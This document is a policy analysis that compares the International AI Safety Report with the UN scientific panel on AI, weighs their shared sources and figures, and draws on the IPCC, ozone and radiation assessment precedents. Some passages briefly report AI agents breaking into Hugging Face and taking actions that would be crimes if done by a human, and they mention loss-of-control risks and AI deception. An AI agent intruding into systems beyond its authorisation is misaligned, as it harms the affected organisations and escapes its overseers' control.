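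Only four of the UN panel's 40 members also worked on the Safety Report, and three of them only advised on it or commented on drafts. Bengio's position matters much more, because he leads both efforts. He knows what each group is working on and can help them avoid duplicating work. But if he misjudges which risks deserve attention, the error could enter both reports. The UN panel's main protection against this is its other 39 members.

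Some companies are also involved in both assessments. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each employ a member of the Panel, and all three reviewed the Safety Report. An official who has read one report and wants a view from outside the industry should not assume that the other provides it, although the companies may not have changed anything in either.

### Shared sources

The Panel cites the Safety Report or its first Key Update at least eight times. Several of these citations support broad judgements, for example that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and that the instruments for governing AI are fragmented and insufficient. The Panel's reference list includes the February edition twice, under different numbers, so anyone counting references would count one document twice.

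On biological misuse, the Panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold", but it cites none of those studies there, and its only reference on the subject is the first Key Update. The Safety Report is more cautious and says the evidence is mixed on whether AI gives people real help with biological weapons. An official who read only the Panel's sentence could end up more certain than the specialists whose work it draws on.

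The two reports also use many of the same outside studies, which is harder to notice when they take different numbers from them. Both cite a persuasion experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues with almost 77,000 participants. The Safety Report cites the finding that conversations with AI moved people's agreement with a political statement by 12 percentage points. The Panel's report cites the finding that further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive. The first number is a change in opinion and the second compares one model with another, so they can look like findings from two separate studies. If a model shifted opinion by eight points before the extra training, a 51% improvement would bring it to about 12.

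### One figure in two reports

The most quoted number about AI progress is probably how quickly the software tasks that AI agents can finish are getting longer. Kwa and colleagues at the research group METR published the original measurement in March 2025. They collected 170 tasks in research and software engineering, from quick repairs to projects that take days, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. They then tested AI models released since 2019 on these tasks and worked out the length at which each model succeeded half the time, or 80% of the time.

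Bengio and colleagues used the 80% success rate for their main chart, which shows a task length of about half an hour in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. They warn that the tasks leave out much of the mess of real work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others, and that an 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses.

The Panel drew on METR's data less directly. Its summary gives a doubling time of four to seven months and attributes it to "one study". The chart later in the report comes from Epoch AI's analysis of METR's newer data. It shows task length doubling every 6.6 months until about October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. The Panel doesn't say which success rate the chart uses, and it leaves out most of the warnings.

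These small differences in doubling time have a large effect on yearly growth. If task length doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3 times in a year. At 4.6 months it grows 6.1 times, and at four months it grows eight times. If the low end of the Panel's range comes from its own chart, rounding 4.6 down to four raised the yearly growth factor by almost a third.

The conclusions also differ. Bengio and colleagues expected agents to handle tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend continued, while the Panel expected them to complete tasks of days or weeks "soon". Both groups used the same series of measurements, from METR, but the Panel had later data. An official could mistake the two forecasts for separate measurements, the second showing faster progress. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, both reports are wrong for the same reason.

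The Panel's same chart includes a better check, Epoch AI's own index, which combines about 40 tests into one scale. The index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. Because it covers many other tests, it is much better evidence that progress has sped up than a second mention of METR's result would be.

### Why agreement may add little

A simple calculation shows how much tracing sources matters. Suppose an official starts with even odds that a claim is true. A source that is right 80% of the time supports the claim, so the official's confidence rises to 80%. Then a second source with the same record also supports it.

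If two independent sources each have an 80% chance of being right about a claim, the chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If they agree, they must be either both right or both wrong, so the probability that the claim is true is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. But if the second source only repeats the first, it would have agreed whether the claim was true or not, so the probability stays at 80%.

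Most pairs of reports fall somewhere in between. If the second report copies the first in half of cases and judges independently in the rest, their agreement raises confidence to about 86%. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often either AI report is right. They still show that an official should count the separate studies behind a claim, not the reports that contain it.

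Independence is just as valuable when the sources disagree, because a source that only repeats another can't reveal a possible error. If the second source had investigated the claim itself and rejected it, the official would have gone back to even odds and known that something needed checking.

### Hazard and risk: the case of glyphosate

Disagreement between assessments can be as misleading as agreement. Two groups working for the World Health Organization (WHO) seemed to contradict each other about the weedkiller glyphosate. In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 a joint meeting of experts for the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

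The cancer agency had assessed hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances. The joint meeting had assessed risk, meaning how likely harm is at the amounts people take in, in this case from traces on food. Both conclusions can be true, because a dangerous substance does little harm to people who hardly come into contact with it. They are also useful to different people. The finding about diet may reassure a shopper, but a farm worker who sprays glyphosate every week can't use it to judge whether the work is safe.

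The distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute. The European Food Safety Authority also assessed the hazard, and in November 2015 it concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. It and the cancer agency disagreed about the hazard itself, partly because the European regulators also used unpublished company studies. So not every conflict between assessors is a misunderstanding about hazard and risk.

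### Apparent conflicts about AI

Much of the evidence on persuasion shows the same split between hazard and risk as the glyphosate assessments. The experiments show that AI can change people's minds, which is a finding about hazard. The Safety Report also says that AI manipulation is not yet widespread, and that AI produced only about 1% of the content that one social media study flagged as misleading. That is closer to a finding about risk. Even a very persuasive message still has to reach an audience, and distributing it often costs more than writing it.

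Cyberattacks are a similar case, but the dates of the assessments matter too. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete attack in the real world without human help. By December, the British institute had watched a model break into a simulated network in every attempt, with no security team to stop it. The two statements are compatible, because the simulation showed what a model can do, while the February statement was about what attackers were reported to have done with one. The February statement was also out of date by December, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during the summer.

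The Safety Report says that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require, while the Panel says that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Both can be true, since systems may be too limited to escape control even where safeguards are unreliable. This is reassuring only while systems remain that limited, and both reports describe systems that are improving quickly.

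The Panel's later brief found three conditions in the Hugging Face breach, and they are almost the same as three that the Safety Report had listed in February. Sharing a framework makes the two documents easier to compare, but if it leaves out an important cause, neither group is likely to notice.

The reports seem to conflict on jobs because they cover different workers. The Safety Report's summary says that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment. The Panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. If this group made up 2% of all workers, even an absolute fall of 15% in its employment would lower total employment by only 0.3%, which would be easy to miss among normal economic fluctuations. A labour ministry could reasonably help young graduates now without concluding that AI is destroying jobs in general.

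The figures on deepfake videos also need care, partly because they measure different things. The Safety Report says that 96% are pornographic, while the Panel says that 99% target women and girls. The Panel's figure probably refers only to pornographic deepfakes, because elsewhere the Panel makes nearly the same point about those. An official should check the original study before citing the 99% figure in a speech about election deepfakes, many of which impersonate male politicians.

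Some differences remain after this checking. For example, both reports cite a test in which AI agents beat human researchers at AI research tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that the test leaves out obstacles in real research, such as unclear goals and long waits to learn whether an idea has worked. The Panel calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because models have improved since.

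One group worries that the test makes AI look too capable, and the other that it makes AI look less capable than it now is. Both concerns are fair, but for an official who wants to know how soon AI will speed up its own development, the first suggests a later date and the second an earlier one. Repeating the test with current models on longer, messier projects would help settle this, but another review of the old results would not.

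### When doing the work twice is useful

The Panel's second look at mathematics was useful because an official who had read only the Safety Report would still have been planning around an outdated forecast. The Safety Report had included a forecasting study about FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the test's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Five months later, the Panel reported a top score of 88% on the test's three main tiers, which also include graduate and research-level problems. The forecast for 2030 had almost certainly come true about four years early.

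Both groups also used CyberGym, which measures whether AI can trigger known flaws in real software. The Panel reported that the best score had reached 83.1%, up from 22.6% a year earlier. This duplication is useful because it adds results from new models rather than repeating an old score.

Rereading the same studies can also be useful. A careful second reader of METR's figure could have asked which success rate the doubling time was based on and whether it was rounded correctly. A reader who compares both reports with the original persuasion experiment learns what each number means. One person with the reference lists can do much of this checking for the ten or so claims that matter most to a decision, so governments do not need two full teams for every check.

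Duplication is most useful where a mistake would have serious consequences and the evidence comes from few sources. Biological misuse fits that description better than any other topic in the table, but the Panel added the least on that topic. By contrast, both reports explain at length that evidence lags behind technology, and officials would lose little if only one did.

### Military AI and other empty rows

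The UN Panel's mandate excludes military AI. The Safety Report's stated scope does not exclude the use of general-purpose AI by armed forces, but the report has no section on this. A defence ministry could read both reports and learn nothing about how often an AI system picks the wrong target, or whether officers under pressure check its recommendations before acting.

Existing work partly fills this gap. The Safety Report covers cyberattacks by groups linked to states, and its section on human autonomy describes how people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which presumably affects soldiers too. Much of either report's material on software flaws applies to armies, since criminals and military hackers can exploit the same flaws. Stanford's AI100 study also raised the use of AI in wars, but it appears only every five years, so it can't replace a regular assessment.

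A state's own biological weapons programme is especially hard to assess. It falls outside the Panel's mandate, and the Safety Report notes that data on how states use AI in this field are often secret. To fill the row, the Panel would need a wider mandate, and governments would have to share information that they have strong reasons to hide. An assessment written only from public sources might give a false impression of how much anyone outside those governments knows.

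Copyright is a much easier gap to close. The Safety Report dropped four subjects in 2026, and the Panel took up three of them (bias, privacy and the environment). The Panel mentions copyright only in passing, once as a legal question for countries that want to attract investment and once in a list of subjects for further study. Both groups were free to cover it, and there are plenty of court cases and studies to review. It seems to have been left out because the two groups had an informal understanding about scope but no shared list of topics.

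Other rows are empty because the research doesn't exist, as with the effects of AI on garment workers in Dhaka. An official should therefore find out why a row is empty before asking for another report. For copyright, a request to either group might be enough. For the garment workers, somebody has to pay for a study first. For military AI, governments would have to change a rule they adopted deliberately, or find a different body to do the work.

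## How other fields have related several assessors to one another

Governments that want to close these gaps can look to climate scientists, ecologists and radiation specialists, who have organised assessments for decades. They have had to decide who assesses what, who may change the text, and whether several bodies should share the work. Their answers suited their own subjects, so the table compares those subjects with AI on the four points most likely to cause trouble.

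| Field | How fast it changes | Who holds the data | Security rivalry | Agreed measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Over decades | Mostly governments and universities | Limited; most disputes are economic | Temperature, greenhouse gas levels |
| Biodiversity | Over years or decades | Governments, universities, local communities | Little | Many, but no single one |
| Radiation | The science is fairly stable | Governments, hospitals, nuclear operators | Strong over weapons, weaker over health | Dose |
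| Ozone | Over years | Scientists had the atmospheric data; companies knew most about substitutes | Little | Ozone levels, later also chlorine and bromine |
| AI | Over months | Mostly companies | Strong | None for overall risk |

No field in the table resembles AI on all four points. An official can still borrow one part of an arrangement if that part doesn't depend on something AI lacks.

### Governments approve every line: climate

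A full IPCC assessment has three long reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit climate change, followed by a synthesis. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the meetings, each of the three is reviewed first by experts, then by experts and governments, and then by governments. Governments then accept the report as a whole. According to the IPCC (2024), acceptance means that the report gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, and does not involve discussing individual lines. Governments discuss only the summary line by line, and the summary is what most ministers and journalists read.

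Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes how a session works. Delegates usually spend about five days going through a draft of some 30 pages. Staff project a passage onto a screen, and delegates who want to change it raise their country's flag. The authors judge whether a proposed change still fits the long report. If delegates can't agree, the governments concerned meet separately with some of the authors and bring back new wording. The chairs need consensus, so the three or four sentences of the introduction alone can take hours.

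Some changes make the text clearer, but others serve national interests. During the approval of the 2022 summary on limiting climate change, Saudi Arabia intervened seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions, which would allow burning fossil fuels if the carbon dioxide is captured. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53. In 2014, governments spent three days arguing about how to group countries, because the grouping could affect who had to cut emissions. They failed to agree, and that year's summary lost four figures and every paragraph on the subject.

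A well-supported finding can survive this treatment. *Changing climate change* follows the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given limit. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and governments reportedly approved that part of the summary last. The summary's authors had heard about the objections beforehand and prepared for them.

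In return for this trouble, governments share ownership of the result, so a minister can't easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegate accepted. The reports also influence climate talks. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable that the reports published from 2021 to 2023 were a "critical element" in the first global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. IPCC co-chairs or authors took part in the discussions and pushed back on countries' arguments.

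Approval also gives developing countries a chance to challenge text that others wrote. In the last two cycles, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries. But Hughes found that the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions when governments approved the summaries of the sixth cycle's three long reports. A country's only delegate can't follow two side meetings at once or stay alert through several nights. The final session of that cycle, in March 2023, ended 49 hours late, according to IISD, which publishes the Bulletin.

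The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle took almost seven and a half years, from October 2015 to March 2023. Most of that time went into writing and reviewing thousands of pages. Line-by-line approval by governments, which people often blame for the length, takes only a week or two per session. The IPCC finished its first cycle, which also included government approval, in 21 months. A short report on AI could therefore go through a similar procedure in perhaps a year, if governments wanted it to.

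The IPCC's member governments disagree about when its next reports should come out. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia want the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change to come out after the second global stocktake ends in November 2028, arguing that researchers and officials in poorer countries need more time. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, but also legitimate concern about inclusion. The same proposal can reflect both, which makes it hard for the other governments to reject.

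Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa reports that governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on the dates. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining options, which put the last of the three reports between September 2028 and July 2029. Governments also failed to agree on a budget. Without one, the secretariat could not have used the money it already had to pay for meetings and everyday work in 2027.

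In early December, governments met online, which was a fast way to address a dispute partly about inclusion. They adopted a partial budget and postponed the timetable again. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part, because many lacked reliable electricity or internet connections.

For AI, the rivalry between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle to line-by-line approval than the time approval takes. A sentence on the concentration of computing power would concern mainly American companies, and one on the misuse of open-weight models would concern many Chinese ones. Either government could hold up a sentence until the others accepted its changes or deleted the sentence. The United States might also stay away, as it has from the Safety Report's 2026 edition, and approval would then give it no ownership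 of the result.

The IPCC's separation of government-negotiated text from the scientists' own text is easier to adopt. Governments could negotiate a few pages on findings that are unlikely to change within a year and let the scientists update the rest.

### Governments choose the questions: biodiversity

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) involves governments most at the start of each assessment. According to Pouget and colleagues, member states help decide its objectives, scope and outline. They also approve the summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. IPBES forms working groups as needed and dissolves them afterwards, whereas the IPCC's three are permanent. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that an IPBES assessment takes about three years.

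Governments have more reason to read an assessment if they agreed beforehand on the questions it would answer. A joint list of topics might also have prevented the gap on copyright. Groups formed as needed would suit AI too, since nobody in 2024 would have set up a permanent working group on agents that break into other companies' systems.

But governments can also use the outline to keep a subject out. Hughes describes how some of the larger emitters resisted chapter headings that would have let IPCC authors analyse how to classify countries. This is harder to notice than a deleted paragraph, because the text was never written. The General Assembly, by contrast, excluded military AI from the UN Panel's work in a public resolution.

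IPBES also accepts a wider range of sources than the IPCC. It uses reports from governments and non-profit organisations when its experts find them relevant and credible, and it draws on indigenous and local knowledge. A community that has fished the same river for generations may know about a decline that no biologist has measured. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be the knowledge of teachers who see how pupils use chatbots, or of call-centre workers whose tasks are changing. Researchers could use their accounts to decide what to investigate, but not to establish how common an effect is.

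The IPCC's 2007 report repeated an error from such a source, predicting that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. The claim came from a report by the environmental group WWF, not from a peer-reviewed study. Line-by-line approval did not catch the error because it was in the long report, not the summary. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts how this error and a controversy over climate scientists' emails led the IPCC to change its procedures.

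An AI assessment can't avoid this risk by accepting only journal articles, so its writers have to check other sources themselves. That is harder when a company owns the data. A glaciologist could check the Himalayan claim against published measurements, but a developer's statement about how often its model refuses dangerous requests may rest on logs that nobody outside the company can see.

Pouget and colleagues say that IPBES's flexibility also made its assessments less consistent and less relevant to policy, and that a 2019 review urged IPBES to do more to feed its work into policy. This suggests that governments won't necessarily use an assessment just because they chose its questions.

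### A chain of three bodies: radiation

In radiation protection, three organisations work in sequence. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) assesses how much radiation people receive and what it does to them. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert group dating from 1928, recommends limits and principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, turns these into safety standards, which national regulators can write into law.

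The dose limit for radiation workers shows how the chain operates. In 1988 UNSCEAR reviewed new research on atomic bomb survivors, which implied that radiation carried a higher risk of cancer than scientists had thought. In 1990 the ICRP cut its recommended limit from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. (A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, and people receive about 2.4 a year from natural sources.) The IAEA put the lower limit into its standards in 1996.

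The ICRP then estimated the risk of fatal cancer for workers at 4% per sievert, or 1,000 millisieverts. At that rate, a year at the old limit of 50 millisieverts adds 0.2% to a worker's risk, and a year at the new limit of 20 adds 0.08%. Researchers can estimate the 4% from data, but whether a nurse should have to accept 0.2% or 0.08% depends on how people weigh safety against cost. Because a separate body makes that choice, governments can argue about the limit without disputing the science.

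This is the most useful part of the chain for AI. Several governments asked the UN Panel for recommendations that its mandate doesn't let it give, and no body in AI has the ICRP's standing. A second group could use the Panel's findings to recommend, for example, which test results should lead a developer to delay a release. Governments and standards organisations could then adopt or reject the recommendation.

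The pace of the radiation system would suit AI less well. The IAEA's standards came eight years after UNSCEAR's 1988 report, and an AI threshold set in 2018 would have been useless by 2026. A similar chain for AI would have to pass on findings within months, perhaps by letting the second group work from the first group's drafts.

A limit also needs a measurable quantity, and AI has no equivalent of dose. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* notes that one database lists 1,600 AI risks in seven domains. The article also cites food security, where the UN uses a five-level scale and a high enough rating can trigger help. Such a scale can work without a single physical unit, but people must agree on what each level means and keep the definitions stable enough to compare one year with the next.

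It also describes how governments assess their own nuclear risks and report to the IAEA. AI institutes could similarly assess their own countries' risks and report them in a common format. National experts know their country's hospitals and power grids better than a panel in New York does. But national reports vary in quality and often arrive late or incomplete, and a government might prefer not to report weaknesses to a rival.

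Radiation is a more encouraging example than climate of how assessment can work between security rivals. The General Assembly created UNSCEAR in 1955, during the nuclear arms race, and both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to it. The committee could study what fallout did to people without discussing how to build a bomb. Rival governments might likewise agree to assess how AI affects civilians while keeping their military systems secret. But other countries could measure fallout that drifted across their borders, whereas if a military AI system picks the wrong target, the army that used it may hold the only record.

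Governments supply UNSCEAR with data and review its drafts, but they don't approve its reports. The General Assembly acknowledges the reports in resolutions, which gives them some political weight. The UN Panel's position is therefore closer to UNSCEAR's than to the IPCC's. Pouget and colleagues doubted that UNSCEAR's model would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR doesn't address economic benefits or safety standards and has only 31 member countries. The UN Panel has to cover economic opportunities for 193 countries in a field that changes every few months, so it can't expect governments to accept its reports as readily.

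### Rival reports brought together: ozone

Ozone researchers once had roughly the problem that AI has now. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. Agencies in several countries then commissioned their own assessments. Robert Watson, a British chemist at the American space agency NASA, counted at least six or seven in about two years. In a 1995 interview, he recalled that industry and others looked at the differences between these reports rather than at what they had in common (published in full in Grundmann 2015, *Interview with Robert Watson*).

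The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), an American review of eight assessments, adds that the American and British reports came from panels of each country's own scientists. None of these reports had enough credibility and legitimacy abroad to support a treaty.

Watson set out to replace them with one international report. A colleague employed by the British government said he couldn't join a NASA project, so Watson asked the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) to put its name to the work, which allowed the colleague to take part. The first joint report came out in 1981. The second, WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, came out in 1986, and by then the sponsors also included the UN Environment Programme, the European Commission, and British, German and American agencies.

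These sponsors could suggest authors and reviewers but did not choose them, and no agency reviewed the text. Watson thought this independence was the key to the report's success. He also avoided taking a public position on regulation while he chaired the work, although he gave way at a Senate hearing in 1985 and called for at least a freeze on CFCs.

Bringing people together settled some of the disagreement. The scientists' models gave different results for different latitudes and seasons, but they all predicted that chlorine would reduce ozone at high altitude, which a reader of six separate reports could easily have missed. Watson thought governments should have one document that set out the majority and minority positions, even if the scientists did not reach a single view.

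The National Research Council concluded that the 1985 assessment was essential to breaking ten years of political deadlock. The Council relied on books by Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, and Richard Benedick, who had led the American negotiators. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the production and use of CFCs.

The report was one of several causes. The Council also mentions changes in international politics and the support of American industry. Watson believed that the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which British scientists had announced in 1985, swayed the Europeans but not the official American position. Benedick and Watson both contributed to the success, so they may overrate the steps they knew best. The safest reading is that the joint assessment removed an excuse for waiting, and governments and companies then had other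 reasons to act.

The ozone merger is an imperfect precedent for a single AI assessment. The ozone reports of the 1970s were mostly national, while the Safety Report and the UN Panel already draw on experts from many countries. Merging the two would add less legitimacy than the ozone merger did, and it would remove a second review of the evidence. Ozone scientists also had one central question, whereas AI assessors have dozens, on subjects from biological weapons to children's schoolwork.

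National test results are a closer match. If an American, a British and a Chinese laboratory each published a different figure for the same model, a company could quote whichever suited it. A joint test under a neutral sponsor would prevent that, provided the sponsor could not edit the results. The Network's joint exercises partly do this, but China does not take part.

The ozone assessors also found a way to use what companies knew. After the Montreal Protocol, a panel on technology and economics set up confidential groups of experts from firms with the same practical problem, such as how to make insulating foam without CFCs. The groups had no outside peer review, so the organisers relied on participants with similar knowledge and competing interests to challenge one another's self-serving claims. The Council considered this the only conspicuous success of its kind among the assessments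 it studied.

Engineers from competing AI developers could probably spot weak claims about safeguards in the same way, but their incentives would differ. The Protocol obliged countries to phase out CFCs, so every firm gained from finding a substitute. AI developers have no comparable deadline, and they might all prefer a report that calls existing safeguards adequate. Confidential groups would work better for a narrow technical problem, such as detecting stolen model files, than for judging whether the companies' products are safe.

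Ozone scientists later devised a measure that combines the chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere, weighted by their effect on ozone. They could then plot this total over time under each proposed rule and show governments when it would fall below a chosen threshold. AI assessors could do the same for one well-defined quantity, such as the number of known victims of sexual deepfakes. A single index for all AI risk would mostly reflect how much weight its designers gave to very different harms, such as a fraud and a pandemic.

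### A national report without formal ties: the Stern Review

In 2005 the British government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to assess the economics of climate change, and the Stern Review appeared about 15 months later, in October 2006. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the world at least 5% of its economic output every year, and that preventing the worst of it would cost around 1%. Although no treaty required anyone outside Britain to consider these figures, Pouget and colleagues say that the UN used the review in its own work, and that this made both the review and the UN's reports more credible and influential.

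It's difficult to say which UN decisions would have been different without the review. But it gave finance ministries an argument in economic terms, and its simple comparison of two costs was easy to repeat. The review also didn't have to be negotiated with 190 governments, which helps to explain how quickly it was finished.

The comparison depended heavily on how much weight Stern gave to future damage. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, close to Stern's, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $25 today, but at 4% it counts as only about $2. The American economist William Nordhaus, among others, thought Stern's rate was far too low. A negotiated report might have presented several rates and reached no memorable conclusion. Stern could choose one, and because the method was public, critics could redo the calculation with another.

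Similarly, the Safety Report began as a project that one government commissioned and others later found useful. The UN Panel cites it without a formal agreement. This arrangement needs no extra resources and can start at once, but the Panel could stop at any time, and there is no guarantee that it will cover what the Safety Report leaves out.

Reliance on company data makes it harder for a national AI report to gain international influence as the Stern Review did. If a British report relies on tests of a model version that only the British institute received, researchers elsewhere can't redo the work as Nordhaus could with Stern's. Readers in China might also suspect that a report based on privileged access to American models reflects Western interests. A national report will be more widely accepted abroad if it uses open-weight models where it can and publishes its methods in enough detail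 for a rival to check them.

### Is climate the wrong model for AI?

Many proposals for an international AI body start from the IPCC. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted an IPCC-like organisation to "feed accurate information to policymakers". The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market group, opposes the idea. Its senior fellow James Broughel replied to Schmidt in *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* that the IPCC's reports have attracted wide criticism. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeated the objection after the Bletchley summit and called the climate assessments "supposedly authoritative".

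CEI generally opposes regulation, which gives it a reason to dislike any report that might lead to more. But supporters of international assessment share some of its doubts. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that later bodies have not matched the IPCC's influence, that the IPCC has become more politicised, and that critics say it makes overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. They also consider AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national strategy. The 2026 deadlock has strengthened their warning.

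They reply that the process has value apart from the text. Officials who spend years working with scientists understand the subject better and carry that knowledge into other negotiations. Oweke adds that the climate and biodiversity bodies have helped bring about collective action when they balanced scientific independence with political support. This is a fair defence of involving governments, but doing so doesn't require the full climate procedure, since IPBES and UNSCEAR involve them in other ways.

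Much of the criticism also concerns government approval of findings, which nobody has adopted for AI. The Safety Report and the UN Panel have the opposite weakness. Governments don't approve their findings, so any government can ignore a finding without contradicting itself.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) instead proposes seeking agreement among researchers. He argues that AI policy has ways to produce evidence and is starting to have ways to synthesise it, but has "a complete void on consensus formation". He wants NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, to fill it. The UN Panel has since partly done so, but a conference could consult thousands of researchers rather than the Panel's 40 members. It would also have to deal with the many participants who work for AI companies, and its members could not commit their governments to anything.

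## Choosing between one body, two reports and many

Governments could rely on a single UN assessment, divide the work between two reports, or let several loosely connected bodies work in parallel, roughly as they do now. Researchers were debating this choice before most of the current bodies existed.

### One UN assessment

The best argument for a single assessment is that it would help the people who have to use it. A small ministry could read one report and follow one set of meetings, without having to find out whether two reports disagree or merely define success differently. Because the General Assembly appoints the authors, even a small country has a vote on who they are.

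*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives this argument some historical support, based on how older international arrangements for trade, the environment and other subjects worked out. The paper is about governance, including binding rules, so not all of its lessons apply to a body that only writes reports, but the lesson about cost does. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have left governments paying for separate secretariats, reporting and travel, and the poorest find it hardest to keep up. In AI, each new body also has to find machine-learning experts, who are in short supply.

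A central body can also weigh subjects against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, companies replaced many ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to resolve the conflict. Similarly, one assessor could present open-weight AI models as the cheapest way for poor countries to access AI, while another described how criminals misuse them, and neither would have to compare the benefit with the harm.

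The UN also has an audience that other hosts would struggle to reach. On 23 September 2026, two days after the UN Panel released its brief on OpenAI's agents, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The Council might have invited somebody of Bengio's standing anyway, but a UN panel makes the invitation easier.

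Cihon and colleagues' main objections to central bodies are that they are slow to set up and brittle afterwards. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while the 125 parties to the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later talks also covered services and patents, so the number of countries was not the only reason they took longer. The UN Panel was much faster, publishing its first report less than two years after governments included the idea in the Global Digital Compact. Governments helped by leaving the Panel to write most of its working rules.

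The objection that a single body would be brittle is harder to answer. A company that wants to influence the evidence would have only one place to lobby, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. Suppose that an assessor has a one-in-ten chance of losing its funding in any given year. With a single assessor, governments would have no funded assessor about once a decade. With three assessors whose funding is independent, all three would lose it in the same year only about once in a thousand years. But each year there would be a 27% chance that at least one of the three lost its funding, so an official who needs all three would be worse off than one who relies on a single assessor.

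Even if the UN chose to have a single assessment of AI risk, other UN bodies might still publish their own. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has issued a brief on AI deception that draws on the Safety Report. A single UN assessment might also be incomplete, since the Panel wrote that its first report considered only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks.

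### Several bodies with loose ties

Political scientists call an arrangement like the present one a regime complex. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe this as a loosely coupled set of specific regimes, meaning that the parts are linked but nobody designed the whole. They argue that climate policy ended up with one because governments' interests differ too much for anything more unified.

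In a 2010 draft of the article, Keohane and Victor argue that existing, untidy institutions should be compared with the best central body that is politically possible, not with an ideal one that governments would never accept. They thought attempts so far to centralise climate policy had worked poorly, partly because a monopoly is hard to correct. Kazakhstan, for example, had tried for over a decade to join the Kyoto Protocol's group of industrialised countries so it could take part in carbon markets, but the Protocol's procedures kept it out.

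When the bodies are only loosely connected, each government can join the ones it finds acceptable. The American government would not take part at all if the UN Panel were the only assessor, and neither would the Chinese government if the Network were the only one. Small groups can also change their plans without asking anybody. Singapore held a second scientific exchange in May 2026, and the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated the previous year's list to reflect the spread of autonomous agents.

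Climate policy is an imperfect defense of this arrangement, though, because Keohane and Victor found many bodies making rules but treat scientific assessment separately. In assessment, the IPCC has universal membership and supplies a shared body of knowledge, alongside a few national studies. Differing interests explain why governments want different rules on emissions, but not why they should need different accounts of what emissions do. So the theory supports having many regulators better than having many assessors. It applies more directly to AI testing, where institutes have different access to models and governments have secrets to protect.

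Loose arrangements can also stay weak for years. The AI summits that began at Bletchley, where governments have received each full edition of the Safety Report, have hosts lined up through 2028. But *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) says the series still depends on informal rules, an agenda set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, and calls for a more durable secretariat. Bengio, a co-author, has an obvious interest in this, since a permanent summit secretariat could perhaps also look after the Safety Report.

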